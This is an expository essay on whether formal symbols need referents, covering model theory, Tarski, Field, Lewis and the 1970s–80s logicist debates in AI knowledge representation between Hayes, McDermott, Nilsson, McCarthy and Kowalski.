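# Whether formal symbols need referents: model theory, use and practical outcomes

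## Formal systems, models and the world

A formal system is a set of symbols with rules that determine, from the symbols' shapes alone, which strings are well formed and which can be derived from which others. Logicians built such systems to make proof exact, and engineers later implemented them in programs that now prove theorems, suggest diagnoses and steer vehicles. The symbols usually stand for something to the people who write and read them, such as a number, a patient or a stretch of road. The rules do not depend on these referents, so a program can apply every rule correctly without any access to them.

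Philosophers, logicians and AI researchers have therefore long disagreed about how such symbols connect with practical results. One view is that they connect through what the symbols denote. The standard account of denotation for formal languages is model-theoretic semantics, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski in the 1930s. Rival views give priority to observations and actions, to rules of inference, to the success of the actions that symbols guide, or to perception. The worry behind this last view is usually called the "symbol grounding problem". All of these views assume some apparatus from logic.

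### The p-q system

Douglas Hofstadter invented a formal system with only three symbols, p, q and the hyphen. It appears in chapter 2 of his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where, as Caviness (2011), in *pq-System Explorer*, explains, it illustrates axioms, theorems and rules of inference. An axiom is a string that the system starts from. A theorem is an axiom or any string derivable from the axioms by the rules. GeoGebra's *The pq-system Axioms and Rules* gives the whole system in two lines:

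- Axioms: `xp-qx-` is an axiom whenever x is a string of hyphens.
- Rule: if `xpyqz` is a theorem, where x, y and z are strings of hyphens, then `xpy-qz-` is a theorem too.

The letters x, y and z mark where hyphens go and are not part of the system, so the first line is a template for infinitely many axioms. Here is a short derivation, with two readings of each theorem.

| Theorem | Where it comes from | Addition reading | Subtraction reading |
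|---|---|---|---|
| `--p-q---` | axiom, with two hyphens for x | 2 plus 1 equals 3 | 2 equals 1 taken from 3 |
| `--p--q----` | the rule, from the line above | 2 plus 2 equals 4 | 2 equals 2 taken from 4 |
| `--p---q-----` | the rule, from the line above | 2 plus 3 equals 5 | 2 equals 3 taken from 5 |

One can produce the left-hand column without arithmetic, since each use of the rule just adds one hyphen to the middle group and one to the last. But arithmetic gives a quick test for theorems, described in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. A well-formed string is a theorem if the total number of hyphens in its first two groups equals the number in the third. Every theorem passes this test because the totals agree in every axiom and the rule adds one to each side. Conversely, one can derive any well-formed string whose totals agree by starting from the axiom with the same first group and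 applying the rule until the middle group is long enough.

The addition and subtraction readings both fit the theorems, and they make exactly the same strings true, so for whole strings they are one arithmetical fact in two wordings. But they give the individual symbols different meanings. On the addition reading, p stands for addition and q for equality, whereas on the subtraction reading, p stands for equality and q for subtraction. Deriving more theorems would not show which of these p "really" stands for.

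Many readings don't fit. If p means "times", the first theorem becomes 2 times 1 equals 3. A good reading can also stop fitting when the axioms change. Hofstadter added a second kind of axiom, `xp-qx`, and a page from Loyola Marymount University lists `--p-q--` among the resulting theorems. Under the addition reading, that is 2 plus 1 equals 2. The rules still work, but anyone who wants true theorems has to change the reading. If q means "is at least", every theorem is true again (2 plus 1 is at least 2). But some true statements are not theorems under this reading. For example, 2 plus 2 is at least 1, but `--p--q-` is not derivable.

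### Interpretation, model, consequence

Logicians have an exact version of "a reading", called an interpretation, for first-order languages, which have names, predicates and logical words such as "not", "and" and "all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines an interpretation as a domain, which is any non-empty collection of things, and an assignment. The assignment gives each name a member of the domain, each one-place predicate a set of members, and each two-place predicate a set of ordered pairs of members.

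Take a language with one name, b, and two predicates, H and A, and write down two sentences:

- ∀x(Hx → Ax), or "everything that is H is A"
- Hb, or "b is H"

In one interpretation, the domain is the set of boilers in a power plant, H is true of those that are too hot, A is true of those that require an alarm, and b names boiler 2. In another, the domain is the whole numbers, H is true of the multiples of four, A is true of the even numbers, and b names 12.

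Whether a sentence is true in an interpretation depends on its parts. Hb is true if the thing assigned to b belongs to the set assigned to H. "Not S" is true if S is not true, and "S and T" is true if both are. A sentence that begins with "for all x" is true if the rest of it holds for every value of x in the domain. A model of a set of sentences is an interpretation in which all of them are true. The number interpretation is a model of the two sentences above, because 12 is a multiple of four and every multiple of four is even. The boiler interpretation is a model of them only if boiler 2 is in fact too hot and every boiler that is too hot calls for an alarm.

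In logic, a model is what the sentences describe, almost the opposite of the engineer's use of the word for a description of something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* repeats a report that the Australian Navy once hired a model theorist to model the behaviour of water.

A sentence S is *derivable* from a set of sentences Γ, written Γ ⊢ S, if some finite series of steps under the rules leads from members of Γ to S. Derivability depends only on the shapes of the sentences. S is a *logical consequence* of Γ, written Γ ⊨ S, if every model of Γ is also a model of S. Tarski proposed this definition in a 1936 paper, which Stroinska and Hitchcock (2002) retranslated as *On the Concept of Following Logically*. He meant it to capture the intuition, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, that when a sentence follows from others, it can never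 happen that the others are all true and it is false. Ab is a consequence of the two sentences about H and A because if b's referent lies in the H-set, and the H-set lies inside the A-set, then b's referent lies in the A-set, whether the things are boilers or numbers.

Two theorems connect derivability with consequence. *Soundness* is the theorem that whatever is derivable is a consequence (if Γ ⊢ S, then Γ ⊨ S). To prove it, one shows that each rule leads only from truths to truths in any interpretation, so a derivation of any length does too. *Completeness*, which Kurt Gödel proved for first-order logic in 1930, is the converse (if Γ ⊨ S, then Γ ⊢ S). On a small scale, the p-q system has both properties under the addition reading, while the enlarged system with q as "is at least" is sound but not complete.

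Soundness is why a machine that only compares the shapes of symbols is useful to people who care about truth. Whatever the symbols stand for, the machine will not derive a false conclusion from true premises. Soundness does not guarantee that the premises are true. Completeness also has limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* notes that, for some languages, derivability in a correct system arguably does not capture every logical consequence.

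### Consequences and outcomes

In logic, consequence is the relation between the premises and the conclusion of a logically valid argument. Murzi and Carrara (2014) use the word this way in *More reflections on consequence*, which discusses two influential accounts of the relation, Tarski's in terms of models and a rival one in terms of proof. In ordinary English, a consequence is also something that an event brings about, and a discussion of how symbols connect with consequences can shift from one sense to the other unnoticed. From here on, "consequence" has only the logical sense, and *outcome* means a practical result in the world that a system produces by processing its symbols.

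Suppose a control program at the power plant stores the two sentences about H and A and derives Ab. A circuit rings a bell whenever the string "Ab" appears in memory. Ab is a consequence of the stored sentences, and the ringing is an outcome. If someone cuts the wire to the bell, Ab still follows from the sentences, but the bell no longer rings. A short circuit can also ring the bell without any derivation.

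The shape of the string triggers the bell. The boiler's heat plays a part only if something, such as a temperature sensor, puts "Hb" into memory when boiler 2 gets too hot. An engineer could describe this whole causal process without the word "denotes", and the rival views disagree about whether that description would leave something out.

### From symbol to structure, from structure to world

Two gaps separate the string "Hb" from a hot boiler. The first is between the symbols and a structure, which is a domain with its sets and relations, and the second is between that structure and the world. Model theory closes only the first. Once someone has specified the structure and said which part of it goes with which symbol, every sentence of the language is true or false in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on model theory suggests treating each state of a database as a structure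 and each yes-or-no query as a sentence, with the answer "yes" exactly when the database is a model of the sentence. If a warehouse database lists a spare pump, the query "is there a spare pump?" correctly gets a yes. If someone took the pump last night but the database still lists it, that answer is correct for the structure but wrong about the warehouse.

Structures can contain anything, so this is not because they are made of numbers. The same entry interprets the sentence "He is killing all of them" by a structure consisting of a certain Alfonso Arblaster and the pigeons in his loft. But a person had to supply that interpretation, and model theorists start work after someone has done so. The entry therefore calls truth in an interpretation "parasitic on plain ordinary truth", and warns that model-theoretic semantics describes the meanings of natural-language sentences but does not give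 them their meanings. The fact that the sentences come out true does not fix their meanings either, since unintended interpretations (which logicians call non-standard models) can make the same sentences true.

The usual proof of completeness shows that every consistent set of sentences has a model by constructing one. In Leon Henkin's version, some of the language's own names serve as the members of the model's domain. A set of sentences can therefore have a model that contains only symbols.

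Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, found the same gap in Tarski's definition of truth. Tarski wanted a definition free of unexplained semantic words such as "denotes", partly so that semantics would fit with physicalism, the doctrine that all facts can be explained in physical terms. Field agrees that Tarski explained how the truth of a whole sentence depends on what its names denote and what its predicates apply to, but finds no explanation of denotation or application themselves. In Field's restatement of the theory, the clause for a name says that it denotes what it denotes. Tarski eliminated the word "denotes" by translating each name, which amounts to a list: a German name N denotes a thing a if N is "Frankreich" and a is France, or N is "Deutschland" and a is Germany, and so on.

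Field argues that even a correct list is not an explanation, and he uses an example from chemistry. The valence of an element is a whole number that represents how it combines with other elements. A chemist of the 1890s could have "defined" valence by listing every element with its number, such as potassium with +1 and sulphur with −2. This would not have explained valence in physical terms; that explanation came early in the twentieth century, from the structure of atoms. Field adds that, by the standards that allow the list, one could reconcile witchcraft with physics by writing down every pair of witch and victim. He points to the causal theories of Saul Kripke and others as a possible source of a physical explanation for names. In these theories, a chain of uses leads back from our word "Cicero" to the man, though Field doesn't think anyone expects a purely causal theory to work.

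How much Field's argument matters depends on what one wants from a theory of truth. Model theory lacks nothing, as Field himself says, because it is concerned only with how truth depends on denotation. The argument is a challenge for those who hold that denotation is a real relation between symbols and things. If it is a fact about the plant that "H" denotes the boilers that are too hot, then something about the program, the sensor or the people who use them must make it so. There is less to explain if this is only the engineer's interpretation.

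In *General Semantics*, Lewis (1970) distinguished between describing possible languages, as abstract systems that associate symbols with aspects of the world, and describing the psychological and social facts that make one of these systems the language a person or population uses. He thought that mixing the two tasks led only to confusion. In his terms, there are two legitimate p-q languages with the same strings and theorems, and p stands for addition in one and equality in the other. If a class of students uses the addition language, this is because of facts about the students, which cannot be discovered by studying the axioms more closely. Philosophers now call the inquiry into such facts metasemantics.

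For the descriptive task, Lewis also required an account of the conditions under which a sentence is true. Some linguists of the 1960s, Katz and Postal among them, explained the meaning of a sentence by assigning it a compound of "semantic markers". Lewis objected that the markers are just more symbols, the vocabulary of an artificial language he called Markerese. One can know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing under what conditions the sentence is true, so a translation into Latin might serve as well. The objection also applies to many casual definitions. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes define an interpretation as a "symbol-word correspondence", but pairing p with the word "plus" only helps a reader who already knows what "plus" means.

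In *On primitives, prototypes, and other semantic anomalies*, the computer scientist Terry Winograd applied the objection to AI programs. He distinguished the question of how symbols relate to the world they are about from the operational question of how to organise a system that handles language. No answer to the operational question, however clever, answers the other one, he wrote, because a program that answers questions is one more object that needs a theory of meaning. He thought that in practice researchers could compare AI formalisms without such a theory, but he worried that unexamined assumptions about meaning might lead them to the wrong problems.

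### Running, checking and explaining

When a system is used in the world, Winograd's two questions become three, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

To run, the boiler program needs memory, rules that match symbols by shape, and wiring for input and output. It can run even if no one has written down an interpretation of its symbols, just as a child can extend the p-q derivation without having heard of addition.

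Before the plant opens, the program's designer will want to know whether its rules could ever lead from true entries to a false one. This question is about truth, and the standard way to settle it is to give the symbols an interpretation and prove that the rules are sound. Other tests are available on some rival views, such as checking whether the program's predictions match later observations.

Suppose the bell has rung at the right times for ten years. A full record of the shape-matching explains each ring, but to explain why the rings coincide with hot boilers, an observer must also refer to the boilers and the sensor. Neither a working program nor a soundness proof settles whether she must also cite the fact that "H" denotes the boilers that are too hot, or whether it is enough that the sensor writes "Hb" at the right moments.

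## The case that symbols need denotations

An engineer who has to approve the boiler program can test it in only some of the situations it will meet. In the 1970s the logicists, a group of AI researchers, argued that she therefore needs to know what its symbols denote. They wanted to express what an intelligent system should know as sentences of logic, stored in a *knowledge base* from which the system would draw conclusions. Many of their colleagues preferred networks of labelled links, or ordinary program code, and rarely said exactly what the links or the code meant.

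The computer scientist Patrick Hayes objected to this in *In Defence of Logic* (1977). He argued that anyone who offers a language for representing knowledge must explain what its expressions mean, because otherwise people can compare such languages only superficially. Model theory provides this explanation without specifying how programs store or process anything, so even a network of links can have a model-theoretic semantics. McDermott's *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!* (1978) supports the same demand with examples of rules and symbols that look harmless until someone asks what they denote.

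### A true rule and a false one

One of these examples uses PTRANS, a symbol for physical transfer. In a simplified notation, the designer gives two kinds of expression their truth conditions:

- `x PTRANS y FROM u TO v` is true if x has ever moved y from u to v.
- `y AT v` is true if y has at some time been at v.

By choosing the word "ever", the designer commits to a definite meaning and can then judge whether a proposed rule is true. One such rule is that if `x PTRANS y FROM u TO v`, then `y AT v`. This rule is true because anything that someone has moved to a place has been there.

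Another rule is meant to capture the idea that nothing moves unless somebody moves it. If `y AT w`, where w is a different place from v, and nobody has moved y to v, then the program may conclude that `y AT v` is false. The rule seems sensible if `y AT w` means "y is now at w", but it fails if the formula means "y has been at w". Suppose a carpenter builds a table in Leeds and a van takes it to York. The table has been in York and nobody has ever moved it to Leeds, so the program wrongly concludes that it has never been in Leeds. McDermott took this failure as a strong sign that the language needs expressions for particular times and events.

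He called the rule about arrival "sound", but unlike a sound rule of logic, it holds only under some interpretations, including the intended one. If PTRANS stood for attempts to move things, for example, the rule would be false. So nobody can tell the good rule from the bad one by their shapes, since both are well formed. A tester could find the mistake by running the program, but only if one of her test cases resembled the table.

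### John Doe's insurance policy

McDermott's other main example concerns production systems, which are collections of rules that each pair a condition with an action. If the conditions have clear denotations and the only action is to add a new conclusion, one can ask whether each rule is true. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors, more or less fit this description. AMORD, which de Kleer, Doyle, Steele and Sussman described in 1977, mostly fit it too, but its users could define a symbol SHOW to direct the search for proofs. `(SHOW p)` apparently meant that the system was currently trying to determine whether p is true. For instance, when the goal was to show "p and q", a rule for "and" set up p as a goal, and then q once the system had proved p.

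McDermott imagined an insurance company that uses AMORD as a database and adds a perverse rule to cancel John Doe's policy if anyone is interested in his health. The rule's condition is `(SHOW (HEALTH JOHN-DOE x))`, where x is a variable. A clerk then asks whose health is bad, which the system stores as `(SHOW (HEALTH Z BAD))`, where Z is a variable. The matching procedure can make the two expressions identical by substituting JOHN-DOE for Z and BAD for x. The condition therefore counts as met, and the system cancels John Doe's policy although nobody asked about him.

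Nobody had decided what SHOW means when its argument contains a variable. The clerk wanted to find some person in bad health, but the matching procedure treated her question as if she were interested in each person's health. McDermott thought this made AMORD "unanalyzable at a crucial point", where only the user's caution could prevent nonsense, though he did not think it made the system worthless.

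The SHOW example supports the case for denotation less than the PTRANS example does, because SHOW does not stand for anything outside the machine. Jon Doyle, who had helped design AMORD, later developed this difference. His *Admissible State Semantics for Representational Systems* (1983) distinguishes external reference, to things such as diseases, from internal reference, to parts of the system itself. A program that stores a false statement about a disease can only retract it. If the statement is about the program's own memory, the program can also make it true by changing the memory.

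For internal meanings, Doyle proposed a definition that does not require anyone to translate the system into logic. Let D be the set of all components that the system could ever contain, so that each state S of the system is a subset of D. The internal meaning of a component d is the set I(d) of the states in which d may occur. If d has to appear together with all the components in some set A, then

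I(d) = {S ⊆ D : A ⊆ S}.

A component d that is purely about the outside world can occur in any state, so I(d) contains every state. Under this method, the designer of the insurance database would have to decide whether `(SHOW (HEALTH Z BAD))` must always appear with `(SHOW (HEALTH JOHN-DOE BAD))`. If so, the cancellation rule works as specified and its author should rewrite it. Otherwise, the matching procedure is at fault. This decision settles the case without giving SHOW a referent outside the system, though Doyle left external meanings to "the standard tools of model theory".

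### Programs that are never finished

McDermott expected some colleagues to answer that the only test of a system, in the long run, is whether it "works". They might add that practical programs never draw all the conclusions their rules allow, so there is little point in asking whether the rules are complete. McDermott replied that a system must be understandable as well as correct. If a program is incomplete, its designers should be able to say where and why. Because practical programs are never finished, he also wanted them to be "additive", meaning that experts could add new, correct rules without making the old ones incorrect.

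Denotations let an engineer check each rule in a program by itself, for the same reason that a soundness proof works. If every rule leads only from truths to truths under one interpretation, so does any series of steps, and adding a rule that passes the same test does not change this. An engineer who can only observe what the program does also has to consider how rules combine, and 500 rules form 124,750 pairs, not counting larger groups.

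For example, a maintenance engineer at the power plant might add the rule "every boiler due for inspection is H" because she takes H to mean "needs attention". Her rule does what she wants when she tries it alone, and the older rule, that everything H requires an alarm, has worked for years. Together, however, they sound the alarm for a cold boiler that is due for inspection. If the plant's documentation had stated that H denotes the boilers that are too hot, she could have seen at once that her rule was false.

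A convention about use, such as "write Hb only when boiler 2's sensor passes the limit", might also have prevented the mistake. So the example shows that engineers need a shared standard for H, but not that the standard has to be truth. Truth has the advantage of covering broken sensors. If the sensor gives a high reading for a cold boiler, the program follows the convention when it writes "Hb", but "Hb" is false.

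McDermott was harshest about KRL, a knowledge representation language by Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd, which he called "a castle in air". He asked who could tell whether two KRL expressions conflict. The question is well defined for sentences with a model-theoretic semantics, because two such sentences conflict if no interpretation makes both true.

He also predicted that large programs without a good foundation were likely to "collapse under their own weight". He based this on engineering judgement and did not compare programs that had a semantics with programs that lacked one. By his own description, AMORD and MYCIN combined a secure semantic base with "patchwork" in areas that nobody understood well, and both worked. This is evidence that a partial semantics helps, but it also shows that a program can be useful in areas its semantics does not cover.

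### Semantics outside the robot's head

Some of McDermott's opponents pointed out that people do not have Tarskian semantics in their heads. McDermott agreed, and added that nobody had claimed a robot should either: "The semantics is for our use, as a tool in analyzing knowledge representations." This concession limits the logicist case to what designers need in order to check, extend and explain a machine. The case does not make denotation part of the machine itself.

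Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of a paper that he published in 1991, made the point exact. Nils Nilsson described a machine and its world by four functions:

- *see* takes the state of the world to an input for the machine.
- *mem* takes the input and the machine's current state, which includes its stored sentences, to its next state.
- *act* takes the input and the machine's state to an action.
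- *effect* takes the action and the state of the world to the next state of the world.

The function *act* operates on sentences only as strings of symbols, and Nilsson stressed that it is not a function of their models. Names that help programmers make no difference to the machine. A designer who writes that every Box is Green could just as well write that every G011 is G023.

Nilsson gives the example of a robot that paints boxes green. It has a rule that if its knowledge base contains the sentence `Box(η)` for some name η, it should paint the object that η denotes. The knowledge base contains `Blue(G17)` and a sentence meaning that everything blue is a box, but not `Box(G17)`, so the robot does nothing. Once *mem* has derived `Box(G17)`, the rule applies and the robot paints the object that `G17` denotes. The new sentence follows from the old ones, so deriving it adds no information about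 the world, but it puts the information into a form that *act* can respond to.

The painting rule itself, though, contains the phrase "the object that η denotes". Something has to guide the brush to this box and not to its neighbour, and the string "G17" cannot do that alone, though a stored position or a link to a camera might. In Nilsson's scheme, such a connection would have to run through *see* and *effect*, and he admitted that the designer knows neither function and has to guess.

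The designer also has to guess what the world contains. Nilsson called her guess, a structure of objects, functions and relations, the *intended model* of the sentences she writes. In his view, the machine knows about the world in the sense that its sentences have a certain set of models, and this set is the designer's best guess about what the world is. She does not have to ask whether the objects in it really exist. She may invent whatever makes the machine perform appropriately, and she revises her guess if the machine performs badly. This is a surprisingly practical position for a logicist, because the symbols have denotations but designers choose them by how well the machine works.

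A machine can sometimes compute with a model instead of deriving sentences, a method Nilsson called *semantic attachment*. The programmer represents part of the intended model with data structures and small programs, such as a table for a predicate Q with an entry for a name A, and the machine evaluates Q(A) by looking it up. This is usually faster than deduction, which establishes that the sentence is true in every model of the knowledge base even though only the intended one matters. But the table also consists of symbols inside the computer, so someone still has to say what its entries stand for.

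### When a token means a concept

Nilsson's designer knows what "Box" stands for because she chose it. In the *Naive Physics Manifesto*, circulated in 1978 and published in 1979, Hayes proposed a test that a set of sentences could pass or fail without reference to anyone's choice. McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, described the Manifesto as a call for an all-out effort to formalise commonsense knowledge in first-order logic. Tarskian semantics was supposed to let researchers study this knowledge without also having to write programs.

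According to Hayes's test, a token means a concept if, in every model of the whole theory, it denotes something we would accept as an instance of that concept. The two sentences about boilers fail this test badly, because in one of their models H is true of the multiples of four. Further sentences about heat, water and pressure would exclude this model and many others. A token therefore gets its meaning from the whole theory, not from a definition of its own, and each new axiom can make that meaning more precise.

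Hayes treated an unintended model as a sign that the theory is too weak. Adding axioms can eliminate some of these models, but no consistent set of axioms can exclude the kind Henkin constructed, whose members are symbols rather than boilers. Hayes also considered using a robot's senses and limbs to tie some tokens to particular things, which would rule out interpretations that ignore those ties. Nilsson required only enough sentences that the remaining differences between the models do not matter for the machine's purposes.

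### McDermott's change of mind

In his 1987 paper, McDermott abandoned the logicist programme, to which he had contributed for a decade. He rejected the premise that much of reasoning is deduction, on which the Manifesto's method depends. A researcher who writes down knowledge without writing a program needs a way to tell what a thinker could do with it. If thinking is mostly deduction, she can work this out from the logical consequences of her sentences, but otherwise she may have to write the program.

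One of his examples was an inference from an empty soda cup to its cause. Someone who finds the cup will probably conclude that a person drank the soda. This is a good guess, but the premise does not guarantee it, because the soda may have been poured away.

McDermott still respected the method he was giving up. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, read his paper as a plea for others to find flaws in its argument, and compared him to a child who has reasons to doubt Santa Claus but does not want to believe them. Bobrow, whose own KRL had been criticized, and Stefik thought McDermott understated the problems with logic. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, first asked what "logicism" means, and considered McDermott too reasonable to have turned against logic altogether.

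John McCarthy, who had proposed in 1958 that machines should store knowledge as sentences, gave up much less. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he accepted that the soda-cup inference involves more than deduction but held that deduction is essential to it. He also argued that, within a simplified description of a situation, people do something very like proving that a plan will work, though they need other kinds of reasoning to convince themselves that the description fits the world well enough. He called logic "the only game in town" and predicted that anyone who devised another general language for common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

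McCarthy also conceded that nobody had yet succeeded in writing down what people know separately from how they use it, and that even the formal treatments of toy worlds had serious unsolved problems. He thought Hayes's own physics took the wrong approach. In a companion note, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), he was optimistic about the logical approach but expected that solving all its problems might take a long time. This defends the research programme but leaves McDermott's complaint about its results so far largely unanswered.

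Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed with McDermott about deduction but drew a different conclusion. He thought the logicists were wrong to treat reasoning as part of an agent's structure, when it is something the agent does. Most of the conclusions that follow from a set of beliefs are useless, so an agent has to choose which ones to draw based on its preferences and plans. Two agents with the same beliefs might be "competent or comatose, depending on their motivations". But a designer can write down preferences and plans before she programs them, just as she can write down beliefs. Doyle therefore thought McDermott was too pessimistic in concluding that the only option is to start programming immediately.

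Nilsson replied that anyone who doubts that logical languages can represent the world should also doubt the languages of science, whose theories are useful even though later ones replace them. This does not answer the argument about deduction, because a theory in physics can be useful, and a logical language can be good enough to state it, even if no physicist arrived at it by deduction. In *Rigor mortis*, Birnbaum (1991) raised a different objection to Nilsson, criticizing the hope that knowledge can be described independently of its use.

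### Which of the 1978 arguments survive

Doubts about how much of thinking is deduction do not weaken the argument from PTRANS, which is about whether a rule is true. If a program outputs that the table was never in Leeds, the output is wrong whether the program deduced it or guessed. Robert Moore's distinction between three uses of logic in AI, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, helps to explain this. Logic can serve as a tool of analysis, as a basis for representing knowledge or as a programming language. A researcher can use logic to analyse a program that contains no logical formulas, so doubts about deduction hardly affect the first use.

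Soundness is too strict to be a general test for rules of inference. "If a cup is empty, someone drank from it" is false, so a designer who admitted only true rules would have to reject it, along with most other useful guesses. Nilsson proposed a replacement that still uses models. The designer prefers some models of the knowledge base because she considers them better guesses about the world. The machine may then draw a conclusion if it is true in all the preferred models, even if it is false in some of the rest. This specifies exactly which guesses the designer has allowed. Whether they are good guesses depends on her preferences, which the denotations of the symbols do not supply.

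The argument about extending programs survives in a weaker form. McDermott had noticed the difficulty himself in 1978. If you have car keys and petrol, and nothing rules it out, you may conclude that you can drive a few hundred miles. You have to withdraw the conclusion when you learn that someone has stolen your tyres. In ordinary logic, new premises never cancel old conclusions. One of the remedies that Nilsson described was a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", which applied to his example of apples gives:

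∀x(Apple(x) ∧ Ripe(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Edible(x))

The machine assumes that as few things are abnormal as is consistent with its other sentences. If someone adds that wormy apples are abnormal and that a certain apple is wormy, the rule about ripe apples is still true, but the machine can no longer use it to conclude that this apple is edible. The new sentences don't affect whether the old ones are correct, as McDermott wanted, but they do change what the machine concludes. An engineer who adds a true sentence about worms therefore has to check again which apples the machine will serve.

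## The case for replacing models with observations and actions

A knowledge base keeps changing while it is in use because sensors and users supply new sentences. In *Logic without Model Theory*, the computer scientist Robert Kowalski argues that this process gives a better account than model theory of how symbols relate to experience. He says model theory is meant to explain how language relates to experience and to specify logical consequence, and he thinks it does the first badly and the second only partly well. He attributes both problems to its assumption that there is a reality of individuals, functions and relations separate from language, which he considers "both unnecessary and unhelpful".

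Kowalski helped found logic programming, in which a programmer writes sentences of logic and the computer runs them by deriving conclusions. His agent still stores sentences and reasons from them, much like the machines the logicists wanted, but he removes the interpretation. He replaces model theory's account of truth, as a relation between a sentence and a structure, with a relation between the sentences in the knowledge base and the sentences that record inputs.

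### Smoke in the kitchen

Kowalski's *observational sentences* record inputs. Each one applies a predicate to names and contains no variables. *Theoretical sentences*, such as generalisations, have no direct counterpart in experience. In his example, an agent observes smoke coming from the kitchen and records this in three observational sentences:

- `isa(smoke1, smoke)`
- `isa(kitchen1, kitchen)`
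- `coming-from(smoke1, kitchen1, time1)`

The agent may have used the name `kitchen1` for years, while `smoke1` is a new name for something it has just come across. Its knowledge base also contains two theoretical sentences:

- Whenever and wherever there is smoke, an earlier ignition caused it.
- Whenever and wherever there is an ignition, there is fire soon afterwards.

From these five sentences, the agent derives that there is, or soon will be, fire in the kitchen, and it compares this conclusion with later inputs. If it later records a fire in the kitchen, the record matches the derived sentence, and for Kowalski this match makes the sentence "true". If it records a smoke machine instead, he says that this would probably refute the conclusion. He needs "probably" because a smoke machine and a fire can be in the same kitchen. Without a further theoretical sentence, such as "smoke from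 a smoke machine does not come from an ignition", the new record does not conflict with anything.

All of these steps compare strings with strings. Kowalski thinks an agent can do nothing else, because it has only its stream of inputs and cannot tell whether they come from a real kitchen or "some form of virtual reality". He therefore explains a hallucination as a record that does not fit the other records, whereas most people would say it does not fit the world.

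### Four things a new input can do

Kowalski calls the process of fitting an input into the knowledge base *knowledge assimilation*. Let T be the knowledge base and P the new input. There are four cases:

- P already follows from T. If the agent sees the fire after deriving that there would be one, it does not need to store the new record. It can, however, give more weight to the sentences about smoke and ignition that led to the correct conclusion.
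- P and one part of T together imply the rest of T. Suppose the agent had stored "there will be fire in the kitchen" as a separate sentence before it saw any smoke. The smoke record and the two generalisations now imply this sentence, so the agent can store the smoke record in its place.
- P contradicts T. The agent has to change something.
- The agent finds none of these relations. It can simply add P, or it can look for an explanation that would imply P and add that instead. If it knows that burning toast gives off smoke, it might store "toast is burning in the kitchen". The explanation should be consistent with T and contain nothing superfluous.

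When an input contradicts the knowledge base, logic does not determine what to change. If the agent has a rule that all smoke comes from ignition and then records that the smoke comes from a smoke machine, it could exempt such machines from the rule or decide that its camera mistook a toaster for one. Kowalski notes that databases often just ignore an input that contradicts them, which would be a poor policy for an agent whose inputs record what it observes. He suggests labelling each sentence with a "degree of confirmation", meaning how useful the sentence has been, or will probably be, in processing other sentences. The agent would then give up the less useful sentences first.

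The agent also has to work quickly, because the next input usually arrives soon after the last. It cannot search for every contradiction, so Kowalski has it consider only derivations that use the new input. This makes his theory more realistic than the standard theory of belief revision by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, which assumes that a knowledge base contains everything that follows from it. But the fourth case then includes inputs that contradict the knowledge base in ways the agent had no time to discover.

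Other people's statements are a different kind of observation for the agent. If John says "All humans are mortal", the agent records only that John said it. It may conclude that all humans are mortal if it already believes that John is trustworthy and wise. In Kowalski's example, it may also conclude that John is a logician or a psychologist, since these are the people who use such sentences as examples.

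Kowalski takes the meaning of John's sentence to be its translation into the agent's mental language. This looks like the theory Lewis rejected, in which the linguist translates English into Markerese. Unlike Markerese, though, the mental language has some sentences that can match inputs. Kowalski's account therefore depends heavily on these observational sentences.

### Where the inputs come from

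Something has to turn the light that falls on a camera into the string `isa(smoke1, smoke)`. Kowalski holds that speculating about the source of the inputs is unnecessary. This may be right for the agent, but its designer has to test the camera software by making real smoke and checking whether the right string appears.

Two fire-fighting robots could receive exactly the same inputs, one in a real kitchen and the other connected to a simulator. They would derive the same sentences, equally "true" in Kowalski's sense, and send the same command to open the sprinkler, but only the robot in the kitchen would put out a fire. Explaining this difference requires mentioning what the robots are connected to. The problem is worse if the inputs misreport what the robot is supposed to achieve.

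Kowalski could reply that the designer is also an agent with a stream of inputs. "The first robot is in a real kitchen" would then be a theoretical sentence in her own knowledge base, which she keeps because it helps her make sense of what she sees. This is a fair description of how she knows about the kitchen. But if the sentence helps her make sense of so much, the assumption of an independent reality is helpful after all, at least to her. The argument also draws a conclusion about what an agent's symbols relate to from what the agent can check, and these may differ. For example, a person can write to her sister even if she cannot check whether the letter arrived.

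### Consequence defined by streams

This objection applies less to Kowalski's second proposal. He keeps the form of Tarski's definition but replaces interpretations with complete and faultless streams of observational sentences. A sentence S is a consequence of a set of sentences Γ if S holds under every possible stream under which all the sentences in Γ hold.

Truth in a stream works much as it does in an interpretation. An atomic sentence such as Hb is true if the stream contains it and false otherwise, a rule that makes sense only because the stream is complete. "For all x, Hx" is true if Ht is true for every term t. A term is a name or a compound expression that works as a name, such as "the father of b". Logicians call such a set of atomic sentences a *Herbrand interpretation*. In model theory, it counts as an interpretation whose domain consists of the language's terms, with each term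 denoting itself.

The boiler sentences from the power plant are a small example. To test whether Ab follows from ∀x(Hx → Ax) and Hb, one adds the negated conclusion, ¬Ab, and checks whether any stream makes all three sentences true. This language has only two atomic sentences, so there are four streams.

| What the stream contains | A sentence that it makes false |
|---|---|
| Hb and Ab | ¬Ab |
| Hb only | ∀x(Hx → Ax) |
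| Ab only | Hb |
| neither | Hb |

Every stream makes at least one of the sentences false, so Ab follows. Kowalski describes a procedure, the *semantic tree*, that shows this without listing the streams in full. It splits the streams by whether they contain Hb, then splits each remaining branch by whether its streams contain Ab, abandoning any branch as soon as it makes a sentence false. Here it would abandon the streams without Hb before splitting on Ab. If the sentences are inconsistent, the procedure ends after finitely many steps, even when the language has infinitely many atomic sentences.

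One can also read the tree as a proof. Each split then applies the rule of inference that if a set of sentences leads to a contradiction both with A and with ¬A, it leads to a contradiction by itself. Kowalski points out that many procedures can be read both ways, and he finds the proof reading more useful.

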